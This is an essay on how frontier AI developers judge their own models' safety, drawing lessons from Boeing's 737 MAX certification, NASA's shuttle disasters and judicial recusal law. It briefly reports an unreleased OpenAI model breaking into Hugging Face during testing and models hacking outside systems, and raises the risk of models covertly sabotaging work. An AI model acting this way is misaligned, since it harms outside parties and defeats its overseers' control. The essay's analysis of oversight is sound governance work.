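# Self-judgment and conflicts of interest in AI developers' own safety decisions

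## How an AI developer decides that its own model is safe

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their newest models can write software, run experiments and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the same abilities make some of them dangerous. A model might help a novice build a biological weapon, break into well-defended networks, or covertly sabotage the work it is given. Before a company puts such a model to use, someone has to decide that its risks are acceptable for that use. Developers mostly make this decision, called a safety determination, themselves.

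The people who decide whether a model is safe have reasons to want a particular answer. They built the model or work alongside those who did, and the company that owns it pays their salaries. Many also hold shares or options, which AI companies commonly include in pay and which gain value when a new model does well. But they also know the most about the model.

The old legal maxim that no one should be the judge in their own cause fits this situation. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases, even if everyone trusts the judge to be fair. The rule covers honest judges too, because a biased ruling can look identical to a fair one, sometimes even to the judge who gives it.

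The maxim covers two separate problems. A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that could sway someone whose duty is to judge impartially. Self-review means assessing work that one did or helped to do. An engineer who owns no shares and tests a safety filter she designed has no financial stake in the result, but she will probably look for faults in the same places she thought to look when she built it. A finance director who owns many shares but never worked on the filter doesn't have that limitation, but has a large financial stake. Taking away the director's shares would remove that conflict of interest, but the engineer would still be reviewing her own work.

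Both problems arise at a public launch and, earlier and less visibly, during internal deployment, when a company uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly.

### Anthropic's procedure, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It was first published in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its procedure centres on the risk report, a developer's written assessment of the dangers of its models and the measures taken against them. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one goes through the following steps.

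1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final determination. They decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they decide on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
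4. The two then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no shares in Anthropic and who choose some of its directors.
5. In one situation the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report themselves. This happens when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

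A developer making a marginal-risk argument claims, roughly, that other companies' models already create the danger, so its own model adds little to it. This can be correct, but every developer can make the same argument, and each could use it to justify adding to a total risk that all of them consider too high. It therefore makes sense to ask for a second opinion when a developer relies on this argument. The weakness is that someone must judge that marginal risk played a "major role" to trigger the second opinion, and the first people to make that judgment will normally be those who wrote and approved the report.

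Outside the exception, the board and the Trust learn of a decision after two executives have made it. The colleagues in the second step may comment but have no vote. The board and the Trust receive their criticism along with the decision, so an executive who overrides the experts leaves a record of it. Anthropic also promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member is among the recipients if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. These provisions make it harder to bury a disagreement, but the two executives still make the decision.

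One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves deployment decisions, oversees the resources that go into safety work, interprets the policy where it is unclear and, together with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves those changes after consulting the Trust. Version 3.4 revised one of the policy's most important thresholds, the one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic explained that the threshold had proved hard to define precisely, which is believable. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the developer will generally move the line or find some way around it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far but still wants developers to keep to the lines, because people rushing towards a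 release are prone to rationalise.

A developer's initial safety judgment can depend heavily on its own staff. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed how Anthropic had concluded that its models could not yet automate its research. Anthropic's tests no longer helped much because the models had reached the top scores on most of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Staff are a reasonable group to ask, since nobody else uses the models on that work every day, but the company is still reviewing itself. The direction of any bias is not obvious, though researchers may lean towards "no" because they are slow to admit that a model could do their job, or because they know that a "yes" would bring the whole company heavier obligations.

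By the autumn the answer had changed. In a filing of 10 November for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", on the strength of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, set that filing beside the document Anthropic had issued a day earlier for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. There the company did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The distinction has consequences, though. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a model that it concludes has crossed this threshold and when the public version leaves out important information. So the duty to bring in outsiders depends in part on a determination by insiders. (The Trust can also ask for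 a review. By Mowshowitz's account it had not done so for the August report.)

Critics have objected for some time to AI developers judging the safety of their own models. In a comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about the 2024 version, one reader objected that the report goes to a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized" to deploy, because holding back might endanger the company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting.

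A developer may choose caution despite commercial pressure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model in order to strengthen its protections. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, which left him judging his own company's progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He argues that a reputation for care benefits the company because it attracts recruits and pushes competitors to copy good practice. If that is right, a developer also has some selfish reasons for caution. Amodei concedes a "real tension" in this strategy, since it works best for the company in front,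 and being in front speeds up the whole field.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a standing group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, the job of overseeing the safety assessment process and recommending safeguards. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The group reviews both, judges how much risk remains, and tells OpenAI's leadership whether it thinks the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Leadership then decides. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees major releases and can delay a release until the company has resolved the committee's safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

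It is disputed who does the first assessment at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its internal practice. In August it announced a rewrite, having found that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the models it was building. The company was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI made that designation itself, and the designation requires it to apply stronger safeguards.

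Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Under the procedure described in February 2025, when a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, the developers prepare safeguards and write the safety case, and a corporate governance body reviews it before general availability (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, operates alongside the forum.

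The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement, but finds its governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Much the same holds for the other two companies, and all three ordinarily leave the decision to people inside the company. They differ in how many people review a model before the decision and in when their directors become involved.

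### Why internal deployment is the hardest case

A public launch attracts scrutiny. Customers try the model, competitors compare it with their own, and journalists ask why a safety test is missing from the accompanying document. Internal deployment gives staff a better model to work with, but there are no customers or launch date, and often no public document, so outsiders may not know the model exists.

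Deploying a model, meanwhile, benefits the developer immediately. Delaying a public release loses it sales for a while, and keeping a model from its own researchers slows the work on its next one. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while the model was available only to certain customers. When the August risk report came out, SiliconANGLE reported that the company estimates its models are already speeding up its AI development.

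That report also revealed an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public model at the time. Anthropic plans to keep it for internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that takes place before such a model goes into service. By Mowshowitz's account, the review was much shorter than the one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people in the company. The evidence came mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved earlier in training. Anthropic then started with limited use in places where it had better controls. Mowshowitz is glad that the review exists, but argues that if the greatest danger comes from internal use, the main review ought to happen before that use becomes widespread.

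Anthropic's written procedure does not settle this. The five steps belong to a report that appears every few months, and models arrive in between. The report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developers or by automating research. At a minimum this includes any model in use for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once the company has made that determination it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and in the next full report it must explain how it decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. For the public, then, the check on an internal deployment comes after the model has started work. (How long outside reviewers get is a separate matter.)

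The other developers have begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it would extend safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. OpenAI's framework applies its conditions for "High" capability models at deployment. Once a model reaches "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made internal deployment a separate stage, with tests of the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and close monitoring of its behaviour.

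A reasonable argument for a short review is that some faults show up only in use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks had revealed failures that none of its existing tests had captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company then paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. More weeks with the old tests might not have revealed these failures. However, the argument supports starting with limited use, and it holds only if someone is monitoring the model.

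An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Nothing in the account suggests that this cost influenced anyone, and the underestimate may have been an ordinary mistake. But the low estimate also saved money, and an outsider cannot tell whether that affected it.

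Anthropic also had a lapse, which lasted longer. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report dates from this period. In August, Mowshowitz notes, the company changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". The original rating had stood for six months, and the public had only the company's word for it. Anthropic did publish the error and correct the rating itself, which can be read as a success for self-judgment.

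### A model that is to start work on Monday

Suppose a frontier developer finishes training a new model on a Thursday. The head of research wants several hundred copies to start work on Monday, writing code, running experiments and helping to train the next model. The company does not plan to sell the new model. Under its rules, which resemble Anthropic's, the chief executive and a safety officer must both approve this use, and the directors and trustees hear about it afterwards. In practice, the executive and the officer will not sign without an assessment from the company's safety testers, so the testers have to be satisfied too.

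| Who | Part in the decision | What a Monday start brings them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Asks for the model | Faster experiments, credit for the model, a rise in the value of their shares |
| Safety testers | Write the assessment | Help with their own backlog, peace with their colleagues, a rise in the value of their shares |
| Engineers who built the safeguards | Comment on the assessment | Approval of their own work, a rise in the value of their shares |
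| Safety officer | Must agree | A good relationship with the chief executive, a rise in the value of their shares |
| Chief executive | Must agree | A lead over competitors, easier fundraising, a rise in the value of a much larger holding |
| Directors | Hear afterwards | A more valuable company, and personal gain for those who own shares |
| Trustees | Hear afterwards | No money |

The engineers would have a conflict of interest even without shares, because the assessment covers safeguards they designed. The trustees are the only people in the table with no financial stake, and they learn of the decision when the model is already running. No customer, regulator or outside assessor has to agree to it. Anthropic requires that outside evaluators own no part of the company (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but its five-step procedure does not require this of the experts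 who draft the report or the two executives who approve it.

Everyone in the table would also suffer if the model did serious damage. After a scandal, the chief executive could lose the job and the staff could lose much of their savings, so not all their interests favour going ahead on Monday. But their incentives are uneven. Suppose the model would make the company's research 25% faster. For every four weeks of further testing, the company would then lose a week's worth of research. That loss is certain and falls entirely on the company, while the harm that testing might prevent is uncertain and, in the worst cases, would fall mostly on people who have never heard of the model.

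On Friday afternoon the lead safety tester reports that the results look fine, but most of them come from a three-week-old version of the model. The tester asks for four more weeks. The safety officer is inclined to agree and takes the request to the chief executive.

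## The case for letting developers decide, and engineering's record with delegated certification

The chief executive can give the testers their four weeks or start the model on Monday. There is a good case for letting the company make that choice.

The company knows the model better than anyone else does. Its staff watched the training, saw the odd failures and know which test results to distrust. An outside assessor might need weeks to learn what the lead tester already knows. The company can also act faster, because someone with the authority to switch off a misbehaving model can do so the same day. A full assessment may describe how to get weapons advice out of the model or how to steal it, so every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. Finally, the company would itself suffer from a wrong decision.

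The arguments from speed and secrecy are weaker than they seem. Speed matters most when someone needs to stop a model, so a rule could let the developer stop a model alone but require a second signature to start one. Secrecy is a reason to limit how many people are involved, but one of them could be an outsider. The argument from knowledge is harder to answer, but it assumes that the people who know the most decide, and here the chief executive decides even though the lead tester knows more.

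The White House has sided with the developers. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact on safety controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the pact "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and presented the signing as proof that companies divided over safety can still govern themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

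Accepting responsibility for a decision doesn't make anyone better at making it. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the knowledge it needed, but the people with that knowledge didn't make the decision.

### What impartiality costs

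In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that the maxim against judging one's own cause is a misleading half-truth. American public law routinely departs from it. Members of Congress vote on their own salaries, federal judges rule on motions accusing them of bias, and many agencies write rules, investigate breaches and then decide the cases. Vermeule thinks some of these arrangements are right because impartiality is one good among several, and people who design institutions sometimes have to give up part of it to get the others.

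The simplest reason to let people judge their own cases is cost. In local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines in the early rounds because a referee for every match would be too expensive, and organisers save the referees for the later rounds. For AI, expertise matters more. People with a stake in a subject have the strongest reason to learn about it, so the best-informed judges tend to be biased. Courts choose impartiality over knowledge when they pick jurors who know nothing about the case, while agencies that regulate complicated industries often make the opposite choice and hire people with close ties to those industries. Institutions may also need independence. If another branch of government set legislators' pay, it could use that power to put pressure on them. Self-interest also motivates people to act when a disinterested official might do nothing.

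Sometimes no impartial judge is available. Whoever has the final say, whether a legislature or the court that reviews its laws, also decides the limits of their own power. In Vermeule's view, it is therefore never enough to object that a decision-maker has a conflict of interest, because the alternatives have conflicts too and one has to compare them.

Vermeule advises asking how much one more precaution would add to those already in place, and looking for substitutes that leave the interested party in charge. For example, the framers of the US Constitution let each chamber of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority couldn't purge its opponents. Anthropic's rule that the board must see the internal criticism is another such substitute.

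The argument is somewhat weaker for companies than for governments. Vermeule is writing about officials who act largely in public and whom voters or Congress can remove. The public finds out when legislators raise their own pay, but people outside the company may never hear of Monday's model. The tennis example also gives less support than it seems to. Vermeule observes that players' calls become more self-serving near the end of a match, and tournaments do pay for referees when the result matters most.

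### How the FAA lets manufacturers certify their own aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can enter service. For more than 50 years, the agency has relied on manufacturers' employees for part of the checking. In this arrangement, called delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff approve the company's products on the regulator's behalf.

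The FAA delegates certification work for reasons that resemble the case for letting AI developers decide. Its staff is limited, aircraft keep getting more complicated, and the engineers who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. In principle, the FAA hands over routine, well-understood work and keeps whatever is new or critical to safety.

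The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of whom the certifying employees answer to. It resulted from an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for the manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA then created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which it authorises whole companies and lets experienced ones choose and manage the people who act for it. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives". They were supposed to exercise their judgment on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them, supervised them and decided on their promotions.

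The representatives' concerns now had to go through Boeing managers and advisers before reaching the FAA's engineers, which spared the agency many enquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that reviewed the 737 MAX at the FAA's request, concluded that these new layers prevented people from raising concerns freely. The FAA office overseeing this work had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of whom were senior.

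Delegation has coexisted with very safe flying. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. It is hard to know how much delegation contributed to that, and the figure leaves out people who fly on American-made aircraft elsewhere. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that a company under strong financial incentives would not always make the right findings about its own designs, and that to assume otherwise "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest too, since their members would have done the extra checking.

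### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor on the fuselage, although the aircraft carried two such sensors.

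Boeing had already fitted a gentler version of MCAS to an Air Force tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and let the pilot stop it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX version could activate repeatedly.

One of Boeing's main goals was to let pilots switch from the old 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In early summer 2013, a group of employees discussed how to describe MCAS, because presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. The authorized representative they then consulted, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

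MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A little over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot had heard about it.

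Much then depended on how Boeing classified the danger. Aircraft engineers sort failures by how bad the outcome would be, and the category determines how rare the failure must be.

| Category | Typical outcome | How rare it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About once in 10 million flight hours |
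| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in ordinary flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the control column, but MCAS overrode that protection. For this reason, Satcom Guru's aviation blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues for a rating of "hazardous".

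Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond as quickly as assumed. Federal guidance gave them four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA about it, because no rule required it to. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. After the crashes, the NTSB, the federal body that investigates air accidents, noted that the pilots had not reacted as the hazard assessments assumed they would.

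The representatives had the expertise to identify the problems. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative raised the problem of repeated activations and of faulty sensor data. Together, these enquiries covered the main technical causes of both crashes more than two years in advance. The concerns stayed inside Boeing, where nobody dealt with them properly.

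Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators, by name and as something new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports this. It found that the FAA had received information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to separate groups, so no one at the agency saw the whole. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's engineers had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

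By then the FAA had given up much of its opportunity to review the MAX itself. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The agency had deliberately kept approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis for itself, but it delegated that too in December 2016.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

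An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If so, a fatal design could be certified even when the manufacturer and the regulator followed the process.

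Boeing also had strong long-term reasons to get MCAS right. The grounding cost it many billions of dollars, and its chief executive lost his job. But people working under cost and schedule targets made the important decisions in small steps. MAX programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the timetable. A company can suffer the consequences of a bad decision even if the risk of those consequences had little effect on the people who made it.

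The pressure reached the certifying staff, whose independence the whole arrangement relied on. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. The survey measured only perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals the pressure changed.

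Self-judgment worked at Boeing at least once. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, the company stopped all test flights of its 21 MAX aircraft because an engine supplier might have shipped defective parts. It acted quickly, out of what it called "an abundance of caution". The decision may have been easier because the suspected fault was another company's and the inspections took only days.

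### Repairing the system after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the people who carry it out. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certifying unit and bars supervisors from interfering with the members' work. A manufacturer must tell the agency about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of a new critical feature. Each of these provisions addresses a particular failure in the history of MCAS.

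The law also called for a panel of outside experts to examine how well delegation was working. The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after part of the fuselage blew out of a MAX in flight. It had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted seven surveys, according to The Air Current. Koenig (2024) reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety, and that some certifying staff doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then made some changes to deter retaliation, but managers could still retaliate, for example through salary decisions, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024). The certifying unit was also losing experienced people. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing,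 in a notice responding to the panel, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

Boeing's certifying staff still feared for their careers more than seven years after the company's own survey, even with a new law in force. That is fairly strong evidence that rules against pressuring staff do little while the employer sets their pay.

The FAA did take back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, which confirm that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. At the end of September 2025 it returned part of this authority, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Boeing never lost its wider authority to check its own designs, which the FAA renewed in 2025 for three years. The agency had so few engineers that it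 would have struggled to check the designs itself.

### NASA's separate line of authority

NASA had the same trouble with its shuttles, which had no outside regulator, so in one respect it is closer to an AI developer. On the evening before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because they feared that the freezing weather forecast for the launch would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the advice on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then conferred off the line, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers voted to launch without giving the engineers a vote. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials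 who gave the final approval had never heard of the engineers' initial advice.

Seventeen years later a piece of foam struck the wing of *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. *Columbia* broke up on its return, and another seven people died. The investigation board noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA was supposed to make managers prove it was safe.

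The lead tester in the Monday example could end up in the same position. Pointing out that the results come from an older version doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The tester will win the argument only if the company waits until someone can show that the model is safe, rather than starting it unless someone can show a danger.

The *Columbia* board recommended a technical authority inside NASA that would own the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then need permission from an engineer whose budget the manager didn't control. Boeing's representatives had a duty to the FAA, but they didn't have this financial protection.

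NASA adopted the idea in modified form, but it is hard to tell from the record whether this made the shuttle safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and it then flew 22 more without a loss. At the old rate of loss, it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights safely.

Engineers have a related practice for software called independent verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification was right for the job. MCAS shows why validation matters. When a sensor gave a false reading, the software did roughly what its designers had specified, but this violated Boeing's own requirement that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. A team that only compared the code with the detailed specification could have approved it.

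IEEE 1012, the standard that engineers commonly use, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and that they choose their own methods. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine. Financial independence means that the builders do not control their budget. NASA set up a facility for this work in West Virginia in 1993, partly in response to the *Challenger* inquiry, and pays for it largely from central funds. The checkers report problems, and others decide whether to fly. This arrangement deals well with self-review, because new people using different methods look in places the builders missed. It helps with a manager's conflict of interest only if the manager has to respond to the checkers' findings.

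### Delegation needs someone to delegate

Like Boeing, AI developers have expert staff who check the company's own products, but they have more freedom than Boeing did. Boeing's representatives worked to standards that the FAA had written, including how often a failure of a given severity may occur, while AI developers largely write their own. California's September 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the recent revisions to their frameworks, but Boeing could not have revised the FAA's definition of a "catastrophic" failure.

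No AI developer can state the chance per hour of use that its model will sabotage the work. Aviation's per-hour failure rates come from decades of flying with parts that behave in much the same way every time. A detailed standard for AI would have to start with cruder requirements, such as which version of a model testers must test.

The larger difference is the source of the authority. A Boeing engineer who approves a design uses power delegated by the FAA, which the FAA can take back, as it did with the power to issue certificates for finished aircraft. A developer acts on its own authority when it puts its own model to use. It needs no certificate first, and the White House accord binds it only morally, so a regulator has nothing to withdraw.

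Under the FAA's own principle, a frontier model would be among the last things to delegate, because it is new and its failures are poorly understood. MCAS was only a small addition to a fifty-year-old design, and delegated certification still failed on the new part. But a regulator can keep only the work it is competent to do. The FAA first intended to keep the stabiliser analysis but later gave it up, and a new AI regulator would probably have fewer experts relative to the task. It might not be impartial either, so Vermeule's warning to scrutinise the alternative decision-makers as well applies here. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about protecting the 787 against lightning.

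Delegation could still be useful for AI. Even with a weak regulator, it would give some of a developer's staff a formal duty to someone other than their employer. Boeing's experience suggests that these staff would also need a direct line to the regulator, an obligation to report doubts as well as breaches, and pay that their managers don't control. A developer's board could provide the last of these without waiting for a regulator by funding the safety testers itself, following the *Columbia* board's approach. It could also require the chief executive to get the testers' consent before starting a new model.

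The lead tester would then have a veto on Friday afternoon, but can now only make a request. The chief executive could still appeal to the directors, most of whom own shares.

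## The case for removing interested people from the decision: recusal and separation of functions in law

Directors who own shares would, like the chief executive, gain from a Monday start, so appealing to them moves the decision from one interested party to several. A possible remedy is to keep the decision inside the company but give it to people who have no stake in it. Those who step aside can still give evidence, so the company would lose little of its staff's knowledge, and no outsider would need to see the model.

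Courts have spent more than 400 years refining two ways to keep interested people from making decisions. Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Separation of functions bars those who build, investigate or argue a case from also deciding it, mainly to keep people from reviewing their own work.

None of the cases binds an AI developer. The American ones rest on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits what governments may do to a person's life, liberty or property, and a company that starts its own model isn't conducting a trial. But the judges had to work out which stakes are likely to distort a decision, and what to do when everyone who could make the decision has such a stake. A company that wants to improve its own procedure faces the same two problems.

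### Judges who own shares and mayors who keep the fines

In 1606 the College of Physicians fined Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, for practising in London without its licence, and it later had him imprisoned. Bonham sued, and in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610) Chief Justice Edward Coke ruled for him, partly because the College's officers had judged a case in which the College stood to keep half the fine. The officers knew far more about medicine than Coke did, so they could have argued, much as AI developers do now, that their expertise qualified them to decide.

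The House of Lords applied the principle to a shareholder in *Dimes v The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852). Lord Cottenham, who as Lord Chancellor was England's most senior judge, had upheld an order in the canal company's favour in its dispute with a landowner, William Dimes. Dimes didn't know that Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of the company's shares. A summary of *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* quotes Lord Campbell, who thought no one could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest. The Lords reversed Cottenham's decision anyway, as a lesson to lower courts to avoid even the appearance of such an influence. After *Dimes*, a judge with shares in one of the parties had to leave the case, even if no one could show that the shares had influenced the judge.

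Under that rule, everyone with shares would have to withdraw from Monday's decision. English courts now ask whether the outcome could realistically and directly affect the judge's interest, according to Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd*, a note on a 1999 judgment. The chief executive's large holding probably meets that test if the model would make the company's research a quarter faster. A safety tester with a small grant of shares is a harder case, because one internal deployment might not noticeably change the value of those shares.

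The leading American case, *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), came from a village court during Prohibition. North College Hill, Ohio, had 1,104 residents, but its mayor could try liquor cases from anywhere in a county of more than half a million people. The mayor received $12 for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal. These fees added about $100 a month to the mayor's salary. The US Supreme Court threw out one of the convictions, although the state argued that the defendant was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine.

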